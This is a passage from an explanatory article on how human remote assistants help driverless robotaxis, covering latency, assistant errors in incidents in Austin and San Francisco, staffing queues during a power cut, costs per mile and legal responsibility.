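The most important limit is that a car that doesn't detect a problem won't request help, and an agent who only answers requests has no reason to look. Staff who monitor a whole fleet, as Zoox's do, might notice some of the problems the car misses. The stranding example doesn't include these failures, because a car that drives where it shouldn't is not stuck.

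### Turning answers into training data

Each time a person helps a car out of trouble, the company gets an example of a situation its software couldn't resolve and what the person did about it. Motional explains that when a person draws a path for the car, the record contains what the sensors detected, how the software classified each object and how far the path stayed from it. The car has also driven the path, which is evidence that it worked. Motional can train a path-generating network on these records without paying anyone to label them.

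The next time a car gets stuck in a similar place, the network can propose a path and the agent only has to review it. A failed path can serve as an example of what to avoid. Motional can also have a new version of its software make suggestions to agents before installing it in the cars, so that people catch some of its mistakes while they are still harmless.

Some evidence suggests that the need for particular kinds of help can shrink. Motional told Markey that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% in early 2026. These are shares, so they don't show whether total requests per mile rose or fell. Motional attributes the change to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance, but it's unclear how much of that improvement came from training on its agents' paths.

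Waymo says that improvements to its automated driving system have "materially reduced" its rate of requests per mile, but it does not give the rate. A company can also reduce requests by setting its cars to send them less readily.

Learning from these answers has limits. Motional trusts a path because a car has driven it successfully, but success may only mean that the car got through. The Austin car also got past the school bus without a crash. Software trained on an exchange like that could learn to repeat the violation, so someone has to review the answers first. May Mobility already searches its records for sessions that its agents could have handled better and recreates them in simulation, though it uses them to train the agents.

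Software also learns less from some answers than from others. A drawn path records dozens of small choices about distance and direction, whereas "the left lane is closed" records only one fact. It doesn't show whether the agent relied on the cones, an arrow board or the workers behind the cones. Software that learns the answer without the reason may fail at the next site if the cones are different.

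The examples come only from scenes in which the car requested help. They can help the software resolve uncertainty it already detects, but they include almost no cases in which it was confident and wrong. Developers have to find those through other sources, such as crash reports, complaints, police citations and searches of recorded drives.

If agents mostly approve the paths the network suggests, its later training data will consist largely of its own suggestions. An agent who approves too readily would then confirm the network's mistakes instead of correcting them. Motional could check for this by having some agents draw a path before they see the network's version.

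## What can go wrong when the human helps from a distance?

Remote assistants can approve a bad suggestion out of habit, as anyone might, but distance adds other problems. Camera images reach them late, they miss much of what a driver in the car would hear and feel, and they usually haven't seen what led up to the request.

### How late the pictures arrive

Latency is the time a message takes to cross a network. Because of it, a remote worker sees the road as it was a moment ago, and the worker's reply takes time to reach the car. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked the seven companies for their average and worst-case latencies. A dash in the table means the office's findings give no figure. The last column shows how far a car moves at 30 miles per hour while one message travels each way.

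| Company | Usual one-way latency | Worst case | Distance per round trip at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | – | 4 m |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | – | 7 m |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | 3–4 m; 13 m at worst |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – | 5 m |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | – | 5 m |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms | 9 m at worst |
| Aurora, Tesla | – | – | – |

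The figures aren't strictly comparable. Waymo says its figures are medians, so half of its messages take longer, and a few could take much longer. Motional's video takes almost four times as long to reach the agent as the agent's reply takes to reach the car, probably because video contains far more data than a short instruction.

Suppose a child steps in front of a car travelling at 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres per second), and a remote worker happens to be watching. If the signal's round trip takes 500 milliseconds and the worker takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels about 27 metres in those two seconds before its brakes come on. Hard braking on a dry road takes roughly another 13 metres.

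Network delay accounts for only 7 of those 27 metres, so the other 20 would remain even with an instant connection. Faster networks therefore won't enable remote staff to take over driving in an emergency, and the ADS has to do the braking.

The car and the remote agent divided the work that way in a collision in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but still hit a student on foot, who reported minor injuries. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency number afterwards and later directed the car to the kerb. At 17 miles per hour, the car would have travelled about 15 metres in the same two seconds.

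Latency matters much less when a car has stopped and needs help with something stationary, such as cones closing a lane. Advice about moving traffic can be out of date when it arrives, however fast the network, because a vehicle crossing at 30 miles per hour travels 67 metres in the five seconds that an agent might need to look and reply. The ADS therefore has to check again that the way is clear before it moves.

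Markey's office points out that no research or federal standard has established how much latency makes remote assistance dangerous. There may be no single limit, since the safe delay depends on how quickly the relevant facts can change.

Delay matters more in remote driving, because the driver has to keep correcting the steering and speed. The office cites a 2019 experiment by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues, in which 28 people drove in a simulator with added latency. They already drove worse at about 300 milliseconds, and they lost confidence in remote driving during the study. Varying the latency did not consistently worsen their driving.

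A later research review, in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026), puts more emphasis on variation in the delay. It concludes that people cope better with small, steady delays than with highly variable ones, and it cites evidence that the variation on 4G networks can degrade remote driving. The delay may have varied less in the simulator than it does on a real network. The 300-millisecond result comes from people who were steering, so it shouldn't be used as a limit for someone answering a question about a parked lorry.

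Connections can also fail altogether, sometimes just when many cars need help. Waymo trains its cars to request remote guidance when they reach a traffic light that isn't working, according to Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026). During the San Francisco power cut, traffic lights and mobile networks failed together, so the cars had more reason to request help while it was harder for their requests to get through.

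### What a remote person misses

Human-factors researchers use the term "situation awareness" for knowing what is around a vehicle, what it means and what will probably happen next. A driver builds this up over minutes at the wheel, but a remote assistant typically starts with none when a request appears on the screen.

Koopman thinks the often-quoted response time of ten seconds may be enough for a driver who is mentally ready and only has to continue along an empty road. If the car requests help because of chaos in front of it, he would allow 45 seconds or a minute, and possibly more for a remote person. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers 134 metres in ten seconds and about 600 metres in 45. These times are his judgement, not measurements, but if they are roughly right, a person who has not been following the drive can probably help only once the car has made itself stable.

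Waymo's agents reply much sooner than that on average. But many of the questions they get are simple, and a quick reply doesn't prove that the agent understood the scene.

Koopman also lists what the remote person's equipment leaves out. The audio may not make clear which direction a siren is coming from, the chair doesn't shake when the car runs over something, and the video can be poor at night. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) adds that latency and degraded video make it harder for a remote driver to understand the scene consistently.

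Some of the best evidence on how distance affects driving comes from Vay, a German remote-driving company. In *Learning from Disengagements*, Hans and Adamy (2025) analysed the records of 25 Vay remote drivers, who covered about 14,300 kilometres on public roads in Las Vegas. Each car had a safety driver on board. The safety drivers took over 183 times because of a remote driver's mistake, about once every 78 kilometres.

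| Remote driver's mistake | Takeovers |
|---|---|
| Did not react in time to another road user or an obstacle | 69 |
| Was leaving the lane | 41 |
| Braked too late for a stop sign or traffic light | 35 |
| Misjudged a light that was turning red | 14 |
| Other | 24 |

Drivers with less than 200 kilometres of remote experience accounted for 27 of the 35 cases of late braking. In 25 of those 27, the remote driver had already called out the sign or light to the safety driver but still didn't brake properly. They had seen it, so sharper video wouldn't have helped. Hans and Adamy suspect that the drivers hadn't yet adapted to driving without feeling the car slow down.

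Lane departures happened mostly at low speed, often in turns, and 32 of the 41 were to the left. Hans and Adamy suggest latency, missing physical feedback or a distorted sense of space as possible causes, but their data can't separate these.

The drivers' accounts support part of this explanation. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, used the same 183 takeovers and added a questionnaire for 19 drivers. Eleven of them called braking a challenge, mainly because they could feel little of the car's movement and found distance and speed hard to judge. The mistakes occurred even though Vay's driving stations are designed to compensate, with a steering wheel that pushes back, a screen that shows how hard the car is braking or turning, and coloured lines that mark the path it will take.

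Most of the takeovers were probably not close to causing a crash. On a severity scale that Hans and Adamy devised, only two involved a significant chance of damage to the vehicle. But the conditions were easy, with daylight, no rain and speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. The average speed was only 13 miles per hour. The count leaves out technical failures, so it isn't the failure rate of the whole system. Hans works for Vay, which supported the research.

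More importantly, Vay's drivers had been controlling the car all along. An assistant who tells a car which lane some cones close doesn't need to feel the brakes, but also hasn't seen the preceding minutes of the drive, as those drivers had. The Las Vegas results are therefore good evidence about remote driving, but only weak evidence about how well someone can help after joining partway through.

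Companies could have staff watch the cars continuously, so that whoever helps already knows the situation. But when a car drives well, the watcher has little to do, gets bored and may miss something that needs a response (NC State, 2026, based on work by Feng and colleagues). Better software lengthens the quiet stretches, which makes it harder to stay alert for the rare trouble that the car itself misses.

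### A wrong "No" in Austin

The school-bus incident of 12 January 2026 happened in daylight, under a clear sky and on a dry road. According to the NTSB, the bus was standing in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street and the Waymo car was in the left eastbound lane, with the other westbound lane and a left-turn lane between them. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop.

Three vehicles then overtook the bus in the westbound lane next to it. The Waymo sent the agent in Novi a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth vehicle passed on the Waymo's other side before the agent replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the extended stop arms, as did the vehicle behind it.

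It seems unlikely that a slow connection gave the agent outdated information, a possibility Markey's office raises. Waymo's median latency is 150 milliseconds for its US offices, including Novi. The car had also been standing there long enough for several vehicles to go by, so even a picture half a second old should have shown the bus in much the same state.

The passing vehicles may have contributed to the agent's error. Three drove between the car's cameras and the bus and could have briefly hidden the stop arms. The agent might also have seen other drivers ignore the bus and assumed that it wasn't loading. Both explanations are guesses, because the NTSB's preliminary account doesn't cover what the agent saw or for how long. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

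The five human drivers who passed the bus made the same mistake without being in another state. But if nobody had replied to the Waymo, it might well have waited until the bus left.

### A red light reported as green

Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* dates the San Francisco assistant's mistake to January 2024. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024) reproduces a Waymo report to the federal regulator that apparently describes the same event, although the report's narrative doesn't mention remote assistance.

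At 10:52 a.m., the car was waiting at a junction with a passenger inside. It started forward on a red light, detected a moped coming from the side and braked to a stop. The moped's rider braked too, fell on the wet road and slid to a halt in front of the car. The vehicles never touched, and nobody reported an injury. Waymo filed the report because the passenger thought the moped might have been damaged.

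### Whether the car can reject bad advice

Companies say their software guards against such mistakes. Waymo says its system can use or reject an agent's advice. Zoox went further, telling Markey that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk.

In San Francisco, a check of this kind partly worked. The software treated the light as green but still braked for the moped, because its sensors detected the moped without human help. The braking probably prevented a collision but came too late to keep the rider from falling.

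In Austin, there was no obstacle for the sensors to detect. Texas requires drivers to stop for a loading school bus because a child may run out from where no driver or sensor can detect them in time. An empty lane is not evidence that it is safe to proceed, so checking for obstacles can't replace the rule.

If a remote assistant draws a path through a parked car, the software can reject it. But when the assistant answers a factual question about the scene, the software can check the answer only against its own interpretation, which was uncertain enough to trigger the request for help.

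Weighing the answer against that interpretation could still catch some mistakes. Suppose the software estimates a 90% chance that a bus is loading, and agents answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the bus is loading is

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8%

Software that treats the answer as evidence would still estimate a 1 in 12 chance that children are boarding, which is surely enough reason for the car to stay put. If it treated the answer as fact, the car would drive on. If the software's initial estimate had been 50%, the same "No" would have lowered it to 1%. These numbers are invented, and Waymo hasn't explained how its software combines an answer with its own estimate.

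However, a car that ignored every "No" in the 90% example would usually be ignoring a correct answer, because correct "No" answers outnumber wrong ones by eleven to one. This would matter little at a school bus, which soon drives off, but at a broken-down lorry the car might wait for hours, and asking for help would have been pointless. A company can therefore program its cars to accept certain answers only rarely, but if they rarely accept any answer, it loses the benefit of remote help.

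The companies' claim is partly true, because the software can often refuse an instruction that would make the car hit something it has detected. Zoox's version is too strong unless its cars can somehow check what is really there when their perception is in doubt. Waymo's weaker statement, that the system *can* reject advice, is consistent with what happened in Austin but gives little reassurance about it.

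The same gap matters for cybersecurity, because an intruder who broke into a company's assistance system could send false answers to many cars at once. The obstacle check would limit the damage, as it does when an agent makes a mistake, but it wouldn't catch a false answer about a traffic light or a bus. Markey's office is particularly concerned about assistance centres abroad, which may be subject to foreign laws instead of American cybersecurity and data-protection rules.

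### What might reduce the mistakes

Replay is the most direct remedy when an agent hasn't seen what happened before the car asked for help. Waymo's agents can already rewind the video, and after a crash that could show them where a pedestrian went. But replay takes time, and it would not obviously have helped in Austin, where the signals were still active when the agent answered. No company seems to have published a comparison of agents' answers with and without replay.

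A second opinion helps less when both agents look at the same obstructed video, because their mistakes aren't independent. In the example, if both agents answered "No" and their mistakes were independent, the chance that the bus was loading would fall from 8% to about 0.1%. If the second agent repeated the first one's mistake half the time, it would fall only to about 4%. The second agent might do better with a different camera view, or a few seconds later.

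A company could ask a second person to confirm an answer only when it would release the car from a legal duty to stop. At a school bus, for example, a wrong "No" sends the car past the children, while a wrong "Yes" only leaves it waiting. Such a check seems inexpensive and sensible, though apparently no one has published a trial of it either.

The evidence for training is better. In the Las Vegas data, Hans and Adamy found that takeovers fell steeply over a remote driver's first 400 kilometres and then levelled off. Drivers with less than 200 kilometres of experience left their lane in a slow turn about once every 197 kilometres, compared with once every 5,080 kilometres for more experienced drivers.

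Some of that improvement may not come from learning. All 25 drivers contributed to the beginners' figures, but only 16 to those for 500 to 800 kilometres. If the weaker drivers dropped out, the average would have improved even if nobody got better. The other nine may also just not have driven that far yet. Either way, the difference is large enough that practice probably had some effect.

Remote assistants may not improve with experience in the same way. A remote driver who turns too wide sees the car drift, and the safety driver grabs the wheel. But an assistant who wrongly answers "No" may just see the request disappear and move on to the next one, learning little unless someone points out the error.

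Companies also screen their remote agents. Waymo checks its agents' driving histories and tests them for colour blindness and spatial recognition. Both tests are relevant to reading a traffic light through a camera, but Waymo hasn't shown how much they reduce wrong answers. No public evidence suggests that poor colour vision caused the San Francisco mistake.

Audits could supply the missing feedback. A reviewer can often tell afterwards whether an agent's answer was right, because the car records the scene as it drives through. In Austin, the bus also had cameras, including some that film vehicles passing the stop arms. The company could show agents their mistakes and use the results to decide which questions need a second person.

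A company could check how often its remote agents give wrong answers with a manageable number of audits. Kalra and Paddock's formula for fatal crashes also applies here, if the failure rate F is the chance that an answer is wrong. To show with 95% confidence that agents err less than once in 1,000 answers, a company would need to audit about 3,000 answers without finding a mistake, and more if it found one. That is far less checking than the 275 million miles of driving needed for fatalities, yet no company appears to have published an error rate for its remote agents.

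A random sample could still include too few of the rare, serious requests. If one request in a thousand concerned a school bus, only about three of those 3,000 answers would involve one, and an auditor would learn almost nothing about the mistake made in Austin. Reviewers would have to sample the rare and serious requests separately and check far more of them.

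## How many people does a driverless fleet need?

An assistant who rewinds the video before answering, or gives a second opinion about a school bus, can't help another car in the meantime. How carefully assistants can handle each request depends on how many requests the company's cars send and how many assistants are on duty. Companies sometimes publish the number of assistants, but rarely the number of requests.

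### What companies have disclosed

The most detailed figures come from Cruise and describe its cars in 2023. That November, a month after the dragging crash, The New York Times reported that workers intervened to help a Cruise car every 2.5 to 5 miles. In CNBC's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023), a Cruise spokeswoman said its driverless cars started a remote-assistance session every four to five miles and were in a session 2–4% of the time. Cruise had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars.

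Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, added that the cars often opened a session before it was clear they needed help, and that many sessions ended before a person looked at anything. Others were quick confirmations, and some took longer because the assistant had to guide the car through a tricky scene. Vogt thought 2–4% was already low enough that there was no "huge cost benefit to optimizing much further".

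These numbers give a rough estimate of session length. At an average of 12 miles per hour, a car needs 22.5 minutes to cover 4.5 miles, and 3% of that is about 40 seconds.

The Times article quoted in DSHR's Blog's *Robotaxi Economics* (2023) also put Cruise's operations staff at 1.5 workers per car, or about 300 people for its roughly 200 cars in San Francisco. Most of them can't have been remote assistants. At one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, Cruise would have needed 10 to 13 on duty at a time. Filling one post around the clock takes just over four people working 40 hours a week, so Cruise would have needed 42 to 56 assistants in total, or about a sixth of the 300. The others presumably cleaned, charged, repaired and fetched cars.

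In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time, including its Event Response Team, for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The fleet had grown to 4,488 by November, so the ratio may have changed.

WeRide (2026), a Chinese robotaxi company, told investors that one remote assistant now covers 40 cars, up from 10 in 2024. It attributes the increase to an upgraded assistance system and software that resolves more edge cases by itself.

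Ratios from different companies are hard to compare, because a company may count every car it owns or only the cars on the road. Waymo's 3,000 cars drove over 4 million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles in an average hour. If a moving car averages 15 miles per hour, about 1,600 were moving at once, and each assistant covered about 23 moving cars, compared with 43 when every car in the fleet is counted.

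### Why the ratio doesn't show how often cars ask

Longport quotes Wang Haojun of Pony.ai, another Chinese robotaxi company, as saying that large-scale Level 4 operation depends mainly on fleet size and the remote-assistance ratio. In his view, the older measure of miles per intervention is no longer useful now that there is no driver in the car. The ratio matters to investors because it largely determines the cost of remote staff, but it is a weak measure of how well the cars drive without help.

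If Waymo's 70 assistants answered requests without a pause and each request took 30 seconds, they could answer 8,400 an hour. With 23,800 miles of driving in that hour, the cars could be getting human help every 2.8 miles, more often than Cruise's cars started a session in 2023. The result depends heavily on the assumed time per request.

| Average time per request | Most that 70 people could answer in an hour | Miles between requests at that rate |
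|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 25,200 | 0.9 |
| 30 seconds | 8,400 | 2.8 |
| 2 minutes | 2,100 | 11 |
| 10 minutes | 420 | 57 |

These figures are upper limits, because people take breaks, some of the 70 handle crashes and calls from the police, and a sensible manager wouldn't plan for staff to be busy every second. If the assistants spent a tenth of their time on 30-second requests, the cars would get human help every 28 miles, and the published ratio would be the same. The upper limits also exclude requests that Waymo's software resolves before anyone answers.

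### Requests as a queue

A remote-assistance centre works much like a telephone call centre, so the same mathematics applies. Let λ be the number of requests that arrive in an hour and S the average time, in hours, that an assistant spends on one. Their product is the offered load:

a = λS

The load is the average number of assistants who would be busy if nobody ever had to wait. With 3,000 requests an hour at 30 seconds each, the load is 25.

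A centre with exactly 25 people would fail, because requests don't arrive evenly. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out how much slack a telephone exchange needs. If c people are on duty and c is larger than a, his "Erlang C" formula gives the chance that a new request has to wait:

P(wait) = A / (A + Σ aᵏ/k!), where A = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a)

and the sum runs from k = 0 to c − 1. Requests that do have to wait will wait S/(c − a) on average. The formula assumes that requests arrive independently of each other, and that handling times vary in a particular way, with many short and a few long.

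For 70 assistants and 30-second requests, it gives these results.

| Requests an hour | Load | Share that have to wait | Average wait for those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 25 | Practically none | Under 1 second |
| 6,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 1.5 seconds |
| 7,200 | 60 | 15% | 3 seconds |
| 7,800 | 65 | 44% | 6 seconds |
| 8,280 | 69 | 86% | 30 seconds |
| 9,000 | 75 | Soon all of them | Keeps growing |

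Doubling the requests from 3,000 to 6,000 an hour barely changes how long cars wait. Tripling them to 9,000 exceeds the 8,400 that the staff can answer, so the backlog grows by 600 an hour for as long as the surge lasts. A manager watching only waiting times would get little warning, because they stay very short until the staff are nearly fully occupied.

Cruise's figures allow a rough check of the formula. If 200 cars spend 3% of their time in a session, the load is 6. At one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, the fleet would have 10 to 13 assistants. With 12 on duty, Erlang C predicts that about 2% of requests would wait. Cruise told CNBC that its staff answered more than 98% of sessions within three seconds. The close match is partly luck, because some sessions ended before anyone looked at them and the pool may have served other cities too. Still, the model seems about right for ordinary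 conditions.

### Why large fleets need fewer people per car

The number of spare staff a centre needs grows roughly with the square root of its load, so a large centre needs proportionally fewer. To keep the share of waiting cars below 1 in 200, a centre needs 8 people for a load of 2.5, 40 for a load of 25, and about 290 for a load of 250. The largest centre therefore handles 100 times the load of the smallest with fewer than 40 times the staff. Its staff are busy 86% of the time, compared with 31% in the smallest.

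This is one reason to be careful when interpreting falling staff ratios. A company whose load grew from 2.5 to 25 would double the number of cars per assistant without improving its software. WeRide's fleet grew while its ratio went from 1:10 to 1:40, so growth may explain part of the change, though probably not all of it.

Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020) were among the first to apply these formulas to driverless cars. In *Beyond safety drivers*, they imagined a national support service, modelled on air traffic control, for a time when driverless cars make up 10% of American traffic. Assuming that a car would need help once every 11,000 miles and that each case would take 10 minutes, they estimated that one remote worker could replace about 14,840 drivers.

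Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, a companion paper with the same main title, analysed a more ambitious form of help. When a car predicts trouble some seconds ahead, the centre simulates many ways the scene could develop and sends each version to a different worker. The car then uses the answer that fits what happens. Each request therefore occupies many workers at once.

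Even so, Daw and colleagues found that staffing grows more slowly than traffic. The Minneapolis area has less than half the annual mileage of Los Angeles, but would need 54% as many workers. With batches of 100, about 2,700 workers could support all 9.3 million vehicles in the New York area at the busiest hour.

The weak point of both papers is the request rate, which they took from California's reports on test cars' disengagements. Cruise reported one disengagement for every 5,205 miles in 2018, but five years later its driverless cars started a remote session every four to five miles, roughly a thousand times as often. Worse software can't explain a difference that large. A driverless car can ask a quick question long before a safety driver would take over, so the number of takeovers is no guide to the number of requests.

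Requests like Cruise's are also much shorter than 10 minutes, but at 40 seconds every 4.5 miles, they take about 160 times as much staff time per mile as Hampshire and colleagues assumed. Their method still works, but the figure of 14,840 drivers is far too low for cars like Cruise's.

### When requests come together

Hampshire and colleagues saw that requests wouldn't always be independent. In their example, a tree falls across a road, and the first car to reach it and the cars close behind it all ask for help. To allow for this, they assumed that the number of requests would vary more than if they were independent. In the New York area, that raised the number of workers needed from 103 to 111 for "bursty" arrivals, and to 122 for "highly bursty" ones.

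An extra 18% would be enough to handle many fallen trees, but not an event that affects most of a city's cars at once. The San Francisco power cut on Saturday, 20 December 2025, was such an event and hit nearly a third of the city. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its passenger service, that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm.

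Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes wait for a remote assistant to confirm that they may go. The assistant usually answers promptly. Some lights were already out at noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours.

At about 3 pm, Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities were losing power. At about 5 pm, the confirmation requests rose well above their usual volume and answers began to take longer. Some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm and hurried to park its cars or bring them back to the depot.

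The filing doesn't explain why the surge came at five. The sun sets around then in San Francisco in late December, so the cars may have become less certain about unlit junctions just as evening traffic built up, but this is a guess.

Such a surge could quickly overwhelm the staff. In an invented example, 800 cars each reach 30 dark traffic lights an hour and ask for confirmation at one in four. That adds 6,000 requests an hour to the 3,000 in the earlier example, for a total of 9,000, or 150 a minute. If 70 people answer 140 a minute, the backlog would reach 280 after 28 minutes, and a car that asked then would wait two minutes. After an hour, the wait would exceed four minutes.

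A real queue would grow more slowly than this, because a car waiting at a junction doesn't reach the next one and send another request. But the waiting car stays in the road, where it can hold up other cars, including other Waymos.

The commission counts a "stoppage event" when a car stands still for at least two minutes and can't proceed without outside help. Waymo's fleet logged 1,593 of these in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, at most 63, someone had to fetch the car, and some of those cars were parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo knew of two cars that police officers, firefighters or other emergency workers had moved by hand.

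Waymo cautions that many of these stops may have been unrelated to dark traffic lights. The count can include cars that stopped in heavy traffic, waited behind a stationary vehicle or reacted to other drivers' erratic behaviour. Waymo says it would need an expert review of each stop to be certain that the car needed the help it received.

That caveat is reasonable, but the number would be easier to interpret if Waymo had also given the count for an ordinary Saturday. Waymo also didn't say how long the stops lasted, so a car that drove on after three minutes and one that blocked a junction for forty would both count toward the 96%.

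### Fixing the cause instead of hiring for the peak

A shared pool of assistants is efficient because cars usually need help at different times. In a blackout, they all need it at once, and the pool has no spare staff. If the same staff also serve other cities, a surge in requests from San Francisco can delay help for a car in Phoenix, where the traffic lights are working.

A company could keep more assistants on duty, about 100 instead of 70, to handle the tripled load of 75 with fewer than 1 in 200 cars waiting. But there is no fixed limit on the size of a surge, and a tenfold one would take about 290 assistants, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day.

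Waymo mainly reduced the number of requests instead. Its staff now get an alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, so they can react before the queue builds up. They can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer requests about dark lights.

Marking an area in effect gives one answer to hundreds of cars, which also means that the number of requests doesn't have to grow with the fleet. The same approach could help with the fallen tree, if the answer to the first car also went to the ones behind it. But a wrongly marked area could affect many more cars than a wrong reply to a single request, by making them more likely to drive through junctions where they should have requested help.

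This fix also works only for power cuts. An earthquake, a flood or a failed software update could produce a surge of different questions, and staff would need time to recognise what the requests had in common. Waymo says it has incident managers on duty around the clock for large disruptions, and in such a case they may well matter more than the number of assistants.

### What remote help costs per mile

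DSHR's Blog used Cruise's staffing to argue that robotaxis couldn't be profitable. It estimated that a $150,000 car costs about $90 a day over five years. A human taxi driver earned about $144 a day after expenses, so a robotaxi with no staff would be $54 a day cheaper. With 1.5 workers per car at the same pay, the robotaxi would cost $306 a day, $162 more than the driver. The blog attributed this mainly to interventions by remote staff.

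The blog's own figures suggest that remote assistance was a small part of the cost. If about a sixth of Cruise's workers were remote assistants, they account for a quarter of a worker per car, or $36 of the $306. Without any requests for help, the robotaxi would still have been $126 a day behind. The blog was right that Cruise's staffing was expensive, but most of the expense apparently came from looking after the cars, in a fleet too small to spread the work.

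The cost of remote help per mile is the hourly cost of the assistants on duty divided by the miles the fleet drives in that hour. If we assume an assistant costs $40 an hour with overheads, Waymo's 70 assistants cost $2,800 an hour. Over 23,800 miles, that comes to about 12 cents a mile, or $1.20 a ride. Having 100 on duty to cover a tripled load would add 5 cents a mile.

By comparison, a human driver who earns $18 an hour and averages 15 miles per hour costs $1.20 a mile. Waymo's cars drove an average of 190 miles a day. At that distance, a car that costs $90 a day works out to about 47 cents a mile before electricity, cleaning and repairs. Remote help is a noticeable expense, but far from the largest.

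Each further improvement in the ratio also saves less. Remote help costs a tenth of an assistant's wage per car when each assistant covers 10 cars, and a fortieth when each covers 40. WeRide's move from 10 to 40 therefore saved 7.5% of a wage per car, and eliminating remote help altogether would save only another 2.5%. WeRide's management already calls this labour cost "marginal". Vogt's remark about Cruise follows the same logic, and Brad Templeton (2023) agreed in *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* that frequent requests for help do not hurt commercial viability.

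Some evidence from China suggests that a robotaxi can cover its costs while people still help it. *Pony.ai Reports 160% Year Over Year Revenue Growth in Robotaxi Services* (2026), a company announcement, states that the company's newest cars reached break-even per vehicle in Guangzhou and Shenzhen within four months of launch. On the best day in Shenzhen, the cars averaged 25 orders and 394 yuan of net revenue each.

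Each company calculates its own break-even per vehicle, and the result depends on which costs it assigns to the car. Pony.ai as a whole lost 1.2 billion yuan in 2025, over 30% more than the year before, according to Caixin Global's *Pony AI Achieves Per Vehicle Profit Milestone in Two Cities* (2026). KrASIA's *WeRide revenue surges on robotaxi growth but losses remain high* reports that robotaxis made up only 22% of WeRide's 2025 revenue, and that the company has yet to show it can earn returns as a mature robotaxi operator.

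These losses don't show that remote help makes robotaxis unprofitable. At $40 an hour, Waymo's assistants would cost about $24 million a year. General Motors spent an average of $588 million a quarter on Cruise in 2023, or about $2.35 billion over the year, nearly a hundred times as much. A company with spending that high wouldn't invest heavily in engineering just to save its assistants' wages.

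The incentive does grow with the fleet. If Waymo drove a hundred times as many miles with the same ratio, its assistants would cost up to $2.4 billion a year, and software that halved the requests might save over a billion. Problems that are too rare to bother with today would then be worth solving. But the cost would still be at most 12 cents a mile, so a service that was profitable with remote help at its present size wouldn't have to eliminate that help to grow.

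## Who is responsible for what a remote human tells the car to do?

Remote assistants' wages add little to the cost of a robotaxi ride, but a wrong answer from one of them could cost far more. If someone is injured, the company, the assistant and the injured person may disagree about who should pay.

Suppose a robotaxi in San Francisco can't tell whether a traffic light is green and asks an assistant in Manila. The assistant wrongly says it is, and the car enters the junction and seriously injures a cyclist who had the right of way. A Waymo assistant made the same mistake in that city in 2024, although nobody reported an injury.

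### Who was driving?

The companies would say that the ADS was driving. Waymo told Senator Markey that its assistants advise the cars "but do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). It said that the car can reject their advice, and called the distinction between advice and control fundamental to its safety model. This view is reasonable, because an assistant who looks at camera images for a few seconds and has no brake pedal can't keep the constant lookout that the law expects of a driver.

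Koopman asks what the assistant was doing, if not driving, when the car crossed on red. He places driving and assisting on a spectrum, and thinks assistants share some of the responsibility for driving even though they don't watch the road continuously. The assistant in Manila made only one decision, but that decision put the cyclist in danger.

The company is probably responsible to the cyclist under either view. If the ADS was driving, the company that built and runs it is responsible for its driving, including its decision to act on a bad answer from the assistant. If the assistant was driving, the company is responsible as the employer, because employers usually pay for harm that their staff negligently cause at work. A company that insists its software makes every driving decision can't easily blame the assistant afterwards.

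The outcome is less clear if one company builds the ADS, another runs the fleet and a third employs the assistants. The law generally holds a business less responsible for its contractors than for its employees, and Thubron describes Waymo's assistants as contractors in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*. Each company could blame another, and the cyclist might need records that only the companies hold to work out whose mistake it was.

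A passenger injured in a crash may have agreed to arbitration when signing up for the service, whereas a cyclist who never used it could normally go to court. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told a Senate committee in February 2026 that arbitration after such crashes often heavily favours the developers and can be secret, according to Land Line's *Recent incidents in Texas show need for AV laws*.

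Punishment is a separate matter from compensation. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Koopman warns against treating remote workers this way because he doubts that blaming "semi-disposable remote assistants" for crashes would make roads safer, especially if they live outside the jurisdiction.

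Koopman's view is therefore more useful for deciding how carefully to train and supervise assistants than whom to punish. The company wrote the question that the car sent to Manila, decided how much weight the software would give the answer, and chose how many requests each assistant had to handle. Unlike the assistant, the company can change all of those things after a crash.

### What the companies told Markey

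In his letters of 3 February 2026, Markey asked the seven companies 14 questions on subjects such as how often people intervene, where those people work, what qualifications they have and how the companies protect the system from intruders. All seven refused to say how often people intervene.

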